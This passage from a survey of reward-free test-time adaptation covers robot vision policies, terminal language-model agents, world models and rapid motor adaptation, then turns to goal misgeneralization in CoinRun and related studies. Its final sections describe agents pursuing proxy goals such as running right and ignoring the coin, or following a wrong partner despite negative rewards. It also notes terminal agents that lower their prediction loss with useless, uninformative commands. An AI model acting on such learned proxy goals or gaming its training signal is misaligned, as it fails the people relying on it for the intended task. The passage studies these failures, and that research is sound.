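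Plain self-training made both models slightly worse, with success rates of 42.9% and 56.8%. It used the same updates as SALT, but its target was the chunk the policy had just produced from the corrupted image. That target repeats any mistake the blur caused and has no information for correcting it.

The leftover helps only if it belongs to the right moment and situation. Shifting it by four movements or replacing it with a plan from another episode of the same task removed the whole benefit. Training on the plan the policy would have made from a clear image, which no deployed robot could obtain, gave a success rate of 56.9%. SALT's targets were therefore nearly as useful as ideal ones, and most of the remaining loss must have other causes.

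#### Why the episode has to begin normally

The first leftover acts much like an anchor. It links a corrupted image to a plan that the policy made when it could still recognise the situation. Without that link, SALT achieves almost nothing, as the SmolVLA results for different starting points of the corruption show:

| Corruption begins | No adaptation | SALT | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the first image | 32.5% | 32.9% | 0.4 |
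| 10% of the way through | 33.5% | 50.0% | 16.5 |
| 25% | 40.0% | 54.1% | 14.1 |
| 50% | 45.1% | 57.0% | 11.9 |
| 75% | 53.9% | 62.5% | 8.6 |

SALT's gain is smallest when vision is disrupted from the start and largest when the disruption follows a short period of clear vision. The gain then shrinks as the disruption comes later, because less time remains for corrections to accumulate. SALT can help a robot whose lights fail during a task, but not one switched on in an unfamiliar room. The arm that pushed its gripper against the table edge was in the second situation, since all its images of the real table were new.

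But the first leftover can't explain the whole gain. When the experimenters skipped only the update at the moment of disruption, SmolVLA still succeeded in 48.9% of attempts, 5 points more than without adaptation. All later targets in that test came from plans based on corrupted images. The same is true when the images are corrupted from the start, but the gain there was only 0.4 points. It is not clear why the two results differ so much. With a single update at the start of adaptation, SmolVLA succeeded in 45.5% of attempts, so the repeated corrections matter too.

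#### When to start updating

The robot does not know when a disruption will come, so SALT uses a gate, a simple test that decides when updates begin. The vision network divides each image into patches and describes each patch by a list of numbers. For patch i, the gate measures how far this description has turned since the last chunk:

dᵢ = 1 − cos(present description, previous description)

Some patches change a lot even in a normal run, for instance where the arm passes. The gate therefore subtracts the patch's usual change mᵢ and divides by its usual spread sᵢ, both measured on 20 normal runs. It limits each result to between 0 and 10 and averages over all patches:

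S = average of clip((dᵢ − mᵢ) / sᵢ, 0, 10)

If S exceeds a threshold, also set from normal runs, updates start and continue until the end of the episode.

The gate makes many errors. With SmolVLA, it started updates in 26.5% of episodes that had no corruption. With GR00T, it failed to start them in 246 of 1,000 corrupted episodes, mostly ones with motion blur or fog. It can also miss gradual changes, because successive images differ very little. The false alarms did little harm, since SmolVLA's success rate without corruption fell only from 71.5% to 70.5%. Updating at every new chunk, without the gate, worked about as well under corruption (54.5%). The gate's main benefit is speed. Constant updating made each planning step take about four times as long as in the unadapted policy, while the gated version took 1.5 times as long under normal conditions.

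#### On a real robot

The experimenters also used a small physical arm to test SmolVLA on three tasks, such as putting a block in a drawer and closing it. They blurred or fogged the camera image digitally, switched off the room lights, or put a mesh over one camera. SALT raised average task progress, a score from 0 to 1 that gives credit for partial completion, from 0.49 to 0.61. Across all disrupted trials, the unadapted policy fully completed the task in 21 of 240 (9%) and SALT in 47 (20%). Without disruption, the policy had completed 30 of 60 (50%), so even the adapted robot stayed well below its normal performance.

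All these disruptions left the original plan valid. If someone moves the cup while the lights are off, SALT will train the policy towards the place where the cup used to be. The method cannot distinguish a new plan that differs because the image is bad from one that differs because the situation has changed.

### Three other sources of evidence

A robot that starts in unfamiliar conditions needs evidence from somewhere other than an earlier plan. VANE, the method of Ji and colleagues, takes it from later camera images. Hiratsuka, Yamamori and Morimoto (2026), in *Verify, Act, Distill*, use a verifier, a separate network trained beforehand to judge possible actions. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Credit-Guided Policy Improvement for Test-Time Adaptive Vision-Language Navigation*, judge each move by how it changes the agent's view. Each approach assumes that something different has stayed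 the same:

| Method | What must have stayed the same | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT, with SmolVLA | The plan made before the disruption is still right | 43.9% | 53.2% |
| Ji and colleagues | Actions change the scene as they did in training | 70.7% | 71.2% |
| Hiratsuka and colleagues | Actions like those in past successes still lead to success | 54.1% | 70.6% |
| Li and colleagues | Views that indicated progress in training still indicate it | 30.4% | 34.7% |

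The tests differ too much to rank the methods by their gains. In particular, Hiratsuka and colleagues told their system which episodes had succeeded, and their largest gain came on tasks with unaltered images.

#### Testing an update on later images

VANE freezes the whole robot model except for its latent prompts, which are learned vectors that the model receives along with the image and instruction. In a built-in prediction task, the model uses the current image and the planned actions to predict what the camera will show eight steps later, as a compact description rather than every pixel. The image the camera actually records then provides the correct answer, so no human label is needed.

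VANE applies each update to a copy of the prompts, so an untested update cannot influence the images used to judge it. The old prompts continue to control the robot while both versions make predictions for the next four comparisons. The new version replaces the old one only if it predicts the most relevant parts of the image better on average, does no worse over the whole image, and wins more than half the comparisons. In one set of tests, 19.4% of the proposed updates passed.

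VANE proposes updates only when the model's attention shifts sharply, which tends to happen when the gripper touches an object. Testing the updates before accepting them evidently mattered more than timing them this way. For a version with a single prompt, the success rate on four simulated tasks was 67.5% without adaptation, 67.3% when VANE accepted every proposed update, and 69.0% when it tested them first.

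With the full set of prompts, adaptation raised the success rate only from 70.7% to 71.2%. Ji and colleagues highlight a larger gain of 3.2 points, but that is VANE's lead over a simpler adapted system with only one prompt, and most of that lead existed before either system adapted. Results on a second simulated robot were mixed, with changes between −0.6 and +1.1 points across four versions of the model.

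Better prediction is also an imperfect test of better behaviour. On the ring of six cells, the wrong encoders predicted every transition perfectly. VANE is less exposed to this problem because it changes only the prompts and makes small steps from a policy that already works. But a harmful update will still pass the test if it improves the predictions.

#### A verifier trained in advance

Hiratsuka and colleagues sample eight action chunks from SmolVLA for the same image. A verifier scores the chunks, and the robot carries out their average, weighted toward those with better scores. The verifier was trained to favor the chunk closest to the recorded action in a demonstration or a successful run. This method raised the success rate on the 40 original LIBERO tasks from 54.1% to 76.4% without changing the policy.

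The second stage makes part of this gain permanent. After ten episodes of a task, the program trains the policy to directly produce the averaged chunks from the successful episodes. A policy whose initial training had stopped early then succeeded in 70.6% of attempts with a single proposal and no verifier. With a more thoroughly trained version, the rate rose from 83.2% to 86.2%.

The full method uses feedback from deployment, because someone or something has to recognise which episodes succeeded. In a simpler variant without a verifier, the policy improved from 54.1% to 63.7% by learning from its own successful episodes, which shows the value of this feedback. SALT's comparison method also trained a policy on its own output, but without information about what had worked, and the policy got worse.

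Leaving out the success labels makes the method fully reward-free. On the original tasks, the policy still improved to 64.4% without them, because the verifier's preferences were informative there. On altered tasks from LIBERO-Plus, the gain without labels was 0.7 points, with a standard error of 1.1, so it may well be zero. With labels it was 3.9 points, from 20.7% to 24.5%. The verifier's preferences may have stopped helping because it judges actions from encoded camera images, which had also changed. Labels could not help on 66 of the 140 altered tasks, because none of the ten episodes on each task succeeded and the policy had nothing to learn from.

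#### Judging a move by the view it produces

Li and colleagues studied agents that follow instructions to navigate buildings they have never visited. One instruction is to go to a small spa room with white walls and bring the soap from the sink. At each point, the agent chooses among a few neighbouring positions, and no one tells it whether it is getting closer.

Before each move, their method estimates how promising every option looks, using measures of such things as progress and how well the view matches the instruction. It then averages these estimates, giving more weight to the moves that the original policy prefers. After the move, it calculates the same measures from the actual new view. The difference is the credit for that move:

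credit = value of the actual view − Σₐ π₀(a) × expected value of a

Suppose the policy chooses the left door with probability 0.75 and the right door with probability 0.25, and their expected values are 0.4 and 0.8. The average, weighted by those probabilities, is 0.5. If the agent goes left and the new view scores 0.2, the credit is 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3, so the proposed update makes that choice less likely. The method keeps the update only if the updated policy agrees better with the credits from earlier moves and stays close to the original policy.

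The method generates this credit itself as a substitute for a reward. Li and colleagues checked it against the true distance to the goal, which the agent never received. On unfamiliar buildings, 15.4% of the proposed updates pointed in the wrong direction. That share rose to 31.2% when the method used only the estimates made before each move, without comparing the options. When the method tested updates before keeping them, 74.1% of those it kept led to more progress over the next few steps, compared with 54.8% when it kept them all.

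The share of instructions the agent completed rose modestly for two navigation policies, from 30.4% to 34.7% for one and from 52.5% to 57.3% for the other. An older method called Tent, which trains a model to be more confident in its own choices, lowered the first policy's rate to 23.7%. Like plain self-training, Tent strengthens whatever the policy already prefers. The credit the agent gives itself can also be wrong, because its measures rely on what progress looked like in the training buildings. If the agent is looking for the entrance to a spa and every corridor in a new hospital looks like one, it will give itself credit for walking down the wrong corridor.

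### Language-model agents that learn from a terminal

Language-model agents face a similar problem, but they observe text instead of images. An agent that works in a computer terminal receives a written task, types a command, reads the output and types the next command. During training, it receives a reward of 1 if automatic tests show that it completed the task and 0 otherwise. In ordinary use, there may be no such tests, but every command still produces output.

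Shrivastava, Kauffmann and colleagues (2026), in *ECHO*, train the agent to predict this output. Their full method adds the prediction loss to the usual reinforcement-learning loss:

L = L_reward + λ L_output

L_output is the average of −log p(x) over the pieces of text x in the terminal's output, where p(x) is the probability the model gave x after reading everything before it. An agent that assigns high probability to a "file not found" message after a mistyped path has a low loss on that message. Computing the added loss requires no further attempts at the task, because the output is already in the record.

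In a later experiment, they removed the reward. They took a model with 8 billion parameters that had already trained for 500 steps with both losses, and trained it for up to 100 more steps on the output alone. The share of tasks that the agent solved rose by 3.8 points on new tasks of the kind used in training, by 10.0 points on a set of Python programming tasks (from about 11%), and by 5.2 points on a mixed set of terminal tasks. It fell by 3.9 points on another set, called TBLite.

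These are the best results each run reached, and choosing when to stop required test scores. An agent in ordinary use would have to stop at a fixed point and might gain less. The starting model had also learned from rewards how to use its knowledge of terminals to solve tasks. The experiment therefore shows that a trained agent can sometimes improve further without rewards, but not that prediction alone could have produced a competent agent.

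This approach relies on the same-task assumption more loosely than the methods for cameras do. It changes the whole model instead of freezing the part that chooses actions, and it does not try to restore old latent states. Shrivastava and colleagues reason that because the same network predicts the output and writes the commands, learning what a command does may also lead to better commands, but the loss does not guarantee this.

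#### When prediction teaches the wrong thing

The gains of 10.0 and 5.2 points required filtering. On unfamiliar tasks, the agent often wrote commands that the system couldn't read, received error messages and got stuck in loops. Training on all of this output could teach the model to predict its own failures, so Shrivastava and colleagues kept only the attempts in which every command was valid. A program can check this without knowing whether the task succeeded, so the filter would also work in deployment. However, it doesn't catch valid commands that do the wrong thing, such as deleting the wrong file.

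The filter did not prevent the loss on TBLite. Shrivastava and colleagues suspect this is because of the kind of output the agent sees. A failed Python script usually prints an error that points to the faulty line, so predicting the error is closely related to fixing it. But many TBLite tasks depend on settings and background processes that the terminal doesn't display unless the agent asks, so the agent can get better at predicting what it sees without learning anything about what it needs to change.

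Too much weight on prediction can cause failure even when rewards are present. Combined training worked well with a prediction weight of λ = 0.05, but at 0.2 some runs collapsed, and the agent produced commands whose output was easy to predict but useless for the task. An agent that chooses its own actions can lower its prediction loss by avoiding informative ones, for example by running commands that print nothing. A network learning from a fixed set of recordings cannot do this.

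#### Changed tools and interfaces

For a language-model agent, a new interface to the same work is like a new camera for a robot. Shrivastava and colleagues' main experiments included such a change, though not as a controlled test. They trained their agents with a simple harness, the program that passes commands to the terminal and returns the output, and tested them on the benchmark TerminalBench-2.0 with a different harness. The 8-billion-parameter agent solved 5.2% of the tasks on the first attempt after training with both losses, and 2.7% after training on rewards alone. The 14-billion-parameter agent solved 10.8% and 5.2%, respectively.

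What the agents had learned about terminals evidently still helped with the new harness. But the tasks changed along with the harness, so we can't tell from the figures how much the switch itself hurt performance. The agents also did not adapt after the switch. A cleaner test would keep the tasks and change only the interface, then compare agents that are allowed to learn from the new output with agents that are not.

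Such a test would also have to separate observation shifts, such as a search tool that returns a table instead of a list, from changed dynamics, such as a delete command that no longer asks for confirmation. An agent that trains on terminal output can learn to predict both changes equally well, but training on prediction loss doesn't teach it to check the file name before deleting.

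## What happens when the dynamics change as well?

Repairing perception does not help the rover with the locked wheel. It has to learn what its commands now do and then choose different ones, with no reward to show which are better. It can do this only if it has kept a description of the goal that remains valid under the new dynamics.

### Relearning the consequences and keeping the goal

Unlike a critic, a world model can represent the goal separately from the consequences of actions, with the goal in its reward predictor and the consequences in its dynamics model. If a fault changes only what actions do, only the dynamics model is out of date.

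The space robots of Orsula and colleagues use DreamerV3 in this way. After the damage, they repeat four steps:

1. The robot acts with its current policy, plus a little random noise, and records its observations and actions.
2. The program adjusts the dynamics model to predict the new latent states better. The encoder and the reward predictor stay frozen.
3. The policy trains in imagination. It proposes an action, the dynamics model supplies the next latent state, and the frozen reward predictor scores that state. Training shifts the policy towards actions with higher predicted returns.
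4. The robot continues with the new policy.

If the rover's front right wheel drags, for instance, the dynamics model learns that equal power on both sides now turns the rover to the right. The policy can then try other power combinations in simulation, using this model, until one keeps the rover on course.

Orsula and colleagues tested this in simulation on three tasks, each with its own kind of damage. The robots had an hour of simulated time to adapt, but took different numbers of steps because their controllers run at different speeds.

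| Task | Damage | Steps in 60 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| A rover crosses an obstacle course | The front right wheel neither steers nor turns | 90,000 |
| A spacecraft follows a moving target | Three of its 12 thrusters are dead | 36,000 |
| A robot arm screws a bolt into a nut | The screwdriver's mount has a 15° bend | 180,000 |

The original training took 20 million steps across 512 simulated environments. The experimenters repeated each adaptation with three random seeds, always starting from the same trained model. This shows how much the adaptation varies, but not how much the results depend on the original training.

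Of the four agents compared, the unadapted one failed badly on all three tasks. An agent trained from scratch on the damaged robot eventually did well, which showed that the tasks were still possible, but it needed far more experience. An adapting agent that received true rewards recovered quickly and nearly matched the agent trained from scratch. The agent that adapted without rewards also recovered quickly at first, but on every task it did worse than the agent with rewards. Its performance then became unstable and declined, most clearly for the spacecraft and the screwdriver.

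An hour of experience was evidently enough for the agent with rewards to learn how the damaged robots moved, so the reward-free agent's weak point is more likely to be its substitute for the reward. The tests were easier than real use in one respect, because the robots received the relative position of their target, or the pose of the bolt, instead of having to find it in an image. The repeated policy training also needs much more computing power than current space hardware can provide.

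### Why the recovery fades

Orsula and colleagues think the latent states probably drift from those the reward predictor was trained on. Suppose that in training, a latent value of 0 meant the screwdriver was exactly aligned with the bolt. If the updates shift the latent values so that 0 now means the tool is two millimetres to the side, the frozen predictor still gives its highest score at 0. The policy then learns to hold the tool two millimetres off, and the predicted reward doesn't reveal the error.

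It may seem that freezing the encoder should prevent this, but DreamerV3 also has a memory. Leaving out some parts, the model is:

hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)

ẑₜ ~ p(ẑ | hₜ)

zₜ ~ q(z | hₜ, oₜ)

r̂ₜ ~ p(r̂ | hₜ, zₜ)

Here h is the memory, ẑ is the latent state that the model predicts before it receives the observation, z is the encoder's latent state, and r̂ is the predicted reward. The adaptation changes f, which produces h, and the prediction rule for ẑ. The weights of the encoder q and the reward predictor are frozen, but both take h as an input, so the meaning of their input can change.

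The adaptation loss does not prevent such a change. It is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the encoder's distribution and the predicted one:

L_dyn = KL( q(zₜ | hₜ, oₜ) ‖ p(ẑₜ | hₜ) )

This requires the prediction and the encoding to agree with each other, but not that either keeps its old meaning for the reward predictor.

The study did not test this explanation directly, but one could do so in the simulator by comparing the frozen predictor's scores with the true rewards during adaptation. If the scores stayed accurate while performance fell, something else would have to be causing the drop.

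#### Decline without drift

Overfitting is another possible cause. In *Adapting World Models with Latent-State Dynamics Residuals*, Lanier, Kim and colleagues (2025) built a world model without a memory, so its latent state depends only on the current observation. With the encoder frozen, the latent states cannot drift, and the frozen reward predictor always receives the kind of input it learned from. Yet when they fine-tuned the dynamics model on a small, fixed set of 40,000 recorded steps, performance eventually deteriorated because the model fitted the details of those recordings too closely. Overfitting may matter less for the space robots, which kept collecting new data. Still, a rise followed by a decline in performance is not enough to show that latent states have drifted.

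The remedy of Lanier and colleagues was to freeze the old dynamics model as well and learn only a correction to it. The old model computes a vector of scores u for the possible next latent states, and a small network δ adds to them:

p(next latent state) = softmax(u + δ(z, a))

The softmax function turns scores into probabilities. If δ is zero, the old predictions remain, so the model only has to learn from the new data what has changed. In four simulated tasks with changes such as wind or reversed controls, this version reached high returns and kept them through three million updates, so when to stop mattered much less.

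The method also worked on a small wheeled robot that follows a lane. With about 17 minutes of reward-free driving data, it was the only tested method that completed laps with reversed controls. A frozen encoder cannot hide the reversal by mirroring its latent states, as in the example of the cart with the backwards motor, so the correction has to be made in the dynamics model. But this requires an encoder that already works on the real images. Lanier and colleagues prepared theirs by altering the training images and building the simulator from a three-dimensional reconstruction of the real track.

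Their data also came from skilled people or expert policies, and an agent that has just lost a wheel has no such expert to learn from. People steered the real robot, mixing good driving with safe random actions. In the simulated tasks, an expert policy for the changed environment generated the data. Data from random actions alone worked only occasionally.

#### Three attempts at pushing a box

In *Few-Shot Residual Adaptation of Pretrained Latent World Models* (Suliga, Vanjani and colleagues, 2026), a robot arm had to push a box to a marked place without turning it. The robot had a goal image instead of a reward predictor, and it chose the action whose predicted result was closest to that image. It succeeded in 86.7% of attempts with an ordinary box, in none with a weight hidden on one side of the box, and in 3.3% with a cloth under half of the track. A robot can still sometimes collect useful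 data from failed attempts.

After only three attempts, which produced 24 camera frames, corrections to the frozen world model raised success to 90% with the weight and 100% with the cloth, measured over 30 attempts each. In simulation, average success with the weight was lower, at 56.7%. The robot was also slow, taking about 28 seconds for each control step.

In a control experiment, the researchers trained a correction on the ordinary box and then used it on the weighted one. It reduced the prediction error almost as much as a correction trained on the weighted box, but the robot succeeded in 6% of attempts instead of 72%. Evidently, most of the prediction error had little to do with the weight, and the small remainder determined whether the box went straight. The correction trained on the weighted box also lowered success with the ordinary box from 85.3% to 54%.

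### A better option that the agent never tries

The agent's own choices determine what data it gets, so a mistake in its world model can persist indefinitely. Suppose a robot can pick up a cup from above or from the side. Its world model predicts that picking it up from above succeeds 60% of the time and from the side 30%. The first figure is correct, but the robot has new gripper pads, and picking the cup up from the side now succeeds 90% of the time. The robot can check its predictions without a reward because it can observe whether it is holding the cup.

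The robot always chooses A. In 100 attempts it picks up about 60 cups, as predicted, but it would have picked up 90 with B. Its prediction error is as low as it can be because the error is measured only on the option the robot used. Another thousand attempts would make the estimate for A more precise but provide no information about B.

This is the closed-loop identification problem. A few different actions would settle the question, unlike with ambiguous observations, where wrong encoders can fit any amount of experience. If the robot tried B five times, it would have a 92% chance of succeeding at least four times. If the old estimate of 30% were still right, that chance would be only 3%, and the robot would lose 1.5 cups on average by making the five trials. Small random noise, like the noise the space robots add to their actions, shows what slightly different commands do, but it will not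 turn a grasp from above into a grasp from the side.

An overestimate corrects itself, because a robot that expected too much of B would try it, fail and lower its estimate. Erring on the side of optimism can therefore help. According to *Adapt for Planning, Not Just Prediction* (Mete, Kalathil and Kumar, 2026), control theorists described the problem in 1979, and P. R. Kumar and A. Becker proposed an optimistic solution in 1982. Their method chooses a model by how well it explains the data, plus a bonus for models under which the agent could earn more reward. In the cup example, the record of 100 attempts keeps the estimate for A near 60%. No data constrain the estimate for B, so the bonus can raise it above 60%. The robot then tries B and learns whether the higher estimate was right.

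#### Learning from prediction errors alone

Wang, Bounou and colleagues (2026), in *AdaJEPA*, adapt a world model while it is planning. A goal image again defines the task. The planner looks for a whole sequence of actions whose predicted results come close to it, and the agent carries out the first part of the sequence. One gradient step then reduces the prediction loss on the latest transitions, and the agent plans again:

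L_pred = (1/N) Σᵢ ‖f(zᵢ, aᵢ) − sg(zᵢ₊₁)‖²

The predictor f computes the next latent state, and N is at most 5. The stop-gradient, sg, makes training treat the actual next latent state as a fixed target, so the encoder can't lower the loss simply by moving the target towards the prediction. By default, the method changes only the last layers of the encoder and the predictor, and discards the changes after each episode.

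Adaptation nearly doubled the share of successful pushes with blocks of unfamiliar shapes, but it helped much less when the physics changed. Wang and colleagues cut the mass of an agent in a maze to a fifth, or increased its damping (the rate at which it loses speed) twentyfold. With a planner that samples many action sequences, adaptation raised success from 82.0% to 86.7% for the light agent and from 76.0% to 78.7% for the damped one. The frozen model had managed 84.0% under normal physics, so it had lost little. Wang and colleagues suggest that it could already infer the new physics from the last three frames. Unfamiliar maze layouts were harder. Adaptation raised success there from 49.3% to 55.3% when it changed the predictor's last layers, and to 70.7% when it changed the first layers instead.

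#### Adding optimism

Mete and colleagues keep this procedure but add a second term to the loss. They call the result OpTTA, for optimistic test-time adaptation:

L = L_pred + α L_plan

L_plan is the average distance between the goal and the latent states that the model predicts for the planner's candidate action sequences. Most tests use 200 sequences. A planner normally reduces this distance by changing the actions, but here training keeps the actions fixed and changes the model so that it predicts they will lead closer to the goal. Without L_pred, which ties the model to what the agent has observed, this would make the predictions more optimistic without any evidence. The weight α on L_plan starts at zero and grows during the episode, but L_plan never influences the model more strongly than L_pred does.

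When only the predictor adapted, OpTTA raised the success rate by an average of 13.5 percentage points over eight groups of tests, while the prediction loss alone raised it by 6.9. When the encoder adapted too, the gains were 13.5 and 7.5 points. The table shows success rates for five of the eight groups, with only the predictor adapting:

| Task and change | No adaptation | Prediction loss only | OpTTA |
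|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a block, corrupted images | 47.8% | 58.3% | 74.0% |
| Pushing a block, new colours | 38.1% | 40.8% | 55.2% |
| Pushing a block, new shapes | 34.7% | 55.2% | 58.3% |
| Maze, changed mass or damping | 85.6% | 87.6% | 89.2% |
| TwoRoom, corrupted images | 61.0% | 57.6% | 57.2% |

The first row comes from a world model called temporal straightening, and Mete and colleagues also tested two other world models on corrupted images of the same task. The cup example explains why optimism should help with new dynamics, but the averages barely measure whether it does. Only two of the 43 combinations of task and change alter mass or damping, and those two left little room for improvement. Three more replace the block with a new shape, which changes both how it looks and where a push sends it. On these three, OpTTA was only about 3 points ahead of the prediction loss. Its largest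 advantages came on changes in appearance.

There is better evidence that optimism itself causes the gains. When Mete and colleagues reversed the sign of the new term, making the model slightly pessimistic, the agent succeeded less often than with the prediction loss alone on both tasks they tried. OpTTA also did not consistently predict the agent's own experience more accurately. On one of two tasks, however, it better predicted a successful route that the agent had never taken, which is what a solution to the closed-loop problem should do.

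In TwoRoom, a navigation task, both methods did worse than no adaptation. Even with clean images, success fell from 93.6% to 93.2% with the prediction loss alone and to 91.2% with OpTTA. Mete and colleagues leave the cause open. Optimism also assumes that the agent can recover from a failed experiment. A robot that drops a cup while learning a new grasp can try again, but a rover that tests a new manoeuvre on a steep slope may not get a second attempt.

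### Recognising conditions practised in training

Relearning takes time, and a walking robot that steps on oil has less than a second before it falls. Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *RMA*, short for Rapid Motor Adaptation, therefore did all the learning in advance. They trained a four-legged robot in a simulator that varied the ground, the load and the strength of the motors. Training had two stages:

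1. The policy receives the true values of 17 physical quantities, such as friction and load, which an extra network compresses into eight numbers c. Reinforcement learning teaches the policy how to walk for each c.
2. Another network learns to estimate c from the robot's last 50 states and actions, which cover half a second. The simulator supplies the correct answers.

On the real robot, no weights change. When a foot slips, the estimate of c changes, and the policy responds the way it learned to respond on slippery ground. With plastic covers on its feet, the robot crossed an oily plastic sheet in 90% of runs.

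This approach also eases the closed-loop problem. One slipping foot reveals that friction is low, and the policy has learned in training how low friction affects movements it has not yet tried on this surface, so the robot doesn't have to test each one separately. The cup example remains difficult, because attempts from above can't reveal new pads that improve only the side grasp.

In simulation, the robot succeeded in 73.5% of trials with the estimate and in 52.1% when the experimenters switched off the estimating network. A policy trained with ordinary domain randomisation succeeded in 62.4%, and one that received the true values succeeded in 76.2%. The test conditions went only slightly beyond those of training, with loads of up to 7 kg instead of 6 kg, for example. The physical robot carried up to 12 kg, twice the training maximum, but Kumar and colleagues still say that training should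 cover the situations the robot will meet.

#### Outside the training range

The method of Röder and colleagues, called DALI, does not need the true physical values even in training. Its context encoder summarises recent history in a vector c and learns by predicting the next observation:

L = E[ ‖o′ − f(o, a, c)‖² ]

Predictions are accurate only if c contains whatever the history reveals about the hidden physics. Röder and colleagues tested DALI on swinging a ball into a cup. In training, gravity ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 times normal, and the string's length from 15 to 45 centimetres. Within these ranges, DALI scored about 0.95. With gravity as low as 0.1 or as high as 2 times normal, and strings from 3 to 60 centimetres, it scored 0.37 when given positions and velocities and 0.27 when given images.

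These scores were still nearly twice those of DreamerV3 with domain randomisation. But agents given the true gravity and string length did no better than DALI, scoring at most 0.28 and 0.24. Working out the physics was therefore not the main difficulty. An agent can know that gravity has doubled and still not know how to swing the ball, because it has never practised under such gravity.

Smaller steps outside the training range can be harmless. Grooten, MacAlpine and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization with a SPARC*, varied a racing car's engine power and mass by up to 25% in training and up to 50% in testing. Rapid Motor Adaptation completed a lap in 99.2% of the settings outside the training range, failing mostly with light, powerful cars. Their own method, which trains the policy and the estimating network together, completed 99.9%. Unusual car models on a 25-kilometre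 track were harder. Rapid Motor Adaptation finished with 78% of these cars and the new method with 89%. An agent that used only its current observation finished with 82%, more than Rapid Motor Adaptation, which suggests that a poor estimate of the context can be worse than none.

#### A joint that stops working

A broken joint is not an extreme value of friction or mass, so no range for those quantities includes it. In *Dynamics Are Learned, Not Told*, the experimenters switched off one motor of a simulated walking body after 200 steps. They compared domain randomisation, Rapid Motor Adaptation and their own method, which groups histories by how the body moves instead of estimating physical values. The table shows the average reward in normal episodes and the reward collected after the failure:

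| Simulated body | Domain randomisation | Rapid Motor Adaptation | Grouping by movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,011 → 182 | 3,102 → 394 | 3,434 → 596 |
| Walker | 4,696 → 739 | 4,139 → 292 | 5,320 → 952 |
| Cheetah | 5,753 → 1,593 | 9,281 → 2,862 | 8,022 → 2,071 |
| Ant | 3,909 → 1,533 | 1,033 → 72 | 4,804 → 1,003 |

Every method lost most of its reward. The second figure leaves out the first 200 steps, but these are only a fifth of a standard 1,000-step episode, so leaving them out explains little of the drop. The experimenters explain that Rapid Motor Adaptation can only choose among the conditions it learned in simulation, and none of those matches a dead motor. Their own method can treat the dead joint as an extremely stiff and heavy one, which is wrong but can still lead to a usable response. That gave it the best result on two of the four bodies. On the ant, plain domain randomisation,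 which makes no estimate, did best.

The damage to the space robots was also of a kind missing from their training. Orsula and colleagues had varied gravity, inertia, friction and outside forces during training, and DreamerV3's memory can infer such quantities from recent steps. Despite this memory, only the agents that changed their weights recovered.

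## What if the agent learned a different goal from the one intended?

An agent can do the wrong thing in new surroundings, even if it perceives them correctly and its commands work as before, because it never learned the intended task. Rewards can't rule this out because they depend only on what happens in training, where several goals may earn the same reward.

The standard example is CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past monsters and other obstacles to a coin, which earns the only reward, 10. The reward function R gives 10 for touching the coin, and R̃ gives 10 for reaching the right-hand end of the level. If the coin is at the right-hand end of every training level, R and R̃ give the same reward at every step of training.

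If the whole training were run twice with the same random numbers, once with each reward function, both runs would produce a network with the same weights, because the rewards received during training would be the same. If the coin is then moved to the middle of the level, the network can't be right for both reward functions. More training on the same levels would not help. Which goal the agent learns depends on its inductive biases, meaning the patterns that its network and training algorithm pick up most easily.

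### CoinRun with the coin moved

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 100,000 generated levels with a coin at the right-hand end, next to a wall. They tested them on levels with the coin in a random reachable place. The agents still dodged obstacles competently but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

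An agent that ignores the coin will often bump into it anyway, so a raw success rate can be misleading. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the test on 50,000 levels. Their agent collected the coin in 59.13% of them, compared with 55.50% for a trivial program that only moved and jumped to the right. They suspect the trained agent did slightly better because it was better at staying alive. In one level, it kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it.

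"Go right" and "go to the end wall" also produce the same behavior in an ordinary level. Langosco and colleagues separated them by making the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time. Its critic, the part that estimates future reward, gave the highest value to positions just before the wall. A visible coin made no discernible difference to the critic's estimates. The critic and the policy, the part that chooses actions, were trained on the same rewards but apparently learned two different wrong goals.

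Goal misgeneralisation requires the agent to remain capable, and it can be hard to tell from behaviour alone whether it has. The robot arm that pushed its gripper against the table edge had evidently learned the right goal, since aligning its latent states largely fixed the problem, but its behaviour might have suggested that it had learned to "go to the edge".

Langosco and colleagues propose a formal test that compares how well two kinds of explanation fit the agent's path: that it is pursuing some goal from a list, or that it is reacting in fixed ways to what lies in front of it. In a small grid world, the test gave a probability above 99.9% that an agent walking to the goal's old position was pursuing a goal, and 7% for an agent that mostly wandered at random. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

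#### An agent that could observe its own reward

Agents can fail at deployment for reasons other than missing rewards. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent in a three-dimensional world that had to visit coloured spheres in a certain order. It received a positive reward for each correct sphere and a negative one for each mistake, and its observations included its past rewards. In training, a partner that knew the order often led the way, so following the partner earned reward.

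The experimenters then replaced the partner with one that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent kept following it and received repeated negative rewards, doing far worse than if it had moved randomly. It had enough information to notice the mistake, but had never needed to use it that way in training.

### Predicting which goal an agent will learn

If training leaves the goal open, the training history may still indicate which goal is likely. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find a coloured shape in small mazes. Twelve agents had a single target, such as a red cross. The other 96 had a second stage of training, with a different target in all but a few cases. Each agent then entered mazes containing two objects, with 100 attempts for each of the 276 possible pairs of 24 objects. The objects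 included colours and shapes that the agents had never seen.

The agents chose fairly consistently. Each agent's preferences could be summarised by one score per object. Ignoring near-ties, these scores predicted which object the agent would reach more often in about 90% of the pairs not used to calculate them. Shape usually mattered more than colour. The cross shape had the strongest influence, and black, the colour of the maze walls, had the weakest. Early goals also persisted. An agent trained first on a blue diamond and then on a cross still favoured blue objects and diamonds.

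Brown and Young explain these results with a model called latent policy gradients. Instead of tracking the millions of weights in the network, it tracks ten numbers w and simulates how training changes them. The value of an object is

V = φ · S w

where φ lists the object's colour and shape as zeros and ones. The matrix S describes how easily the agent learns each feature, and how learning one feature affects others. The probability of reaching object A, when the alternatives are object B or neither, is

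P(A) = exp(V_A) / (exp(V_A) + exp(V_B) + 1)

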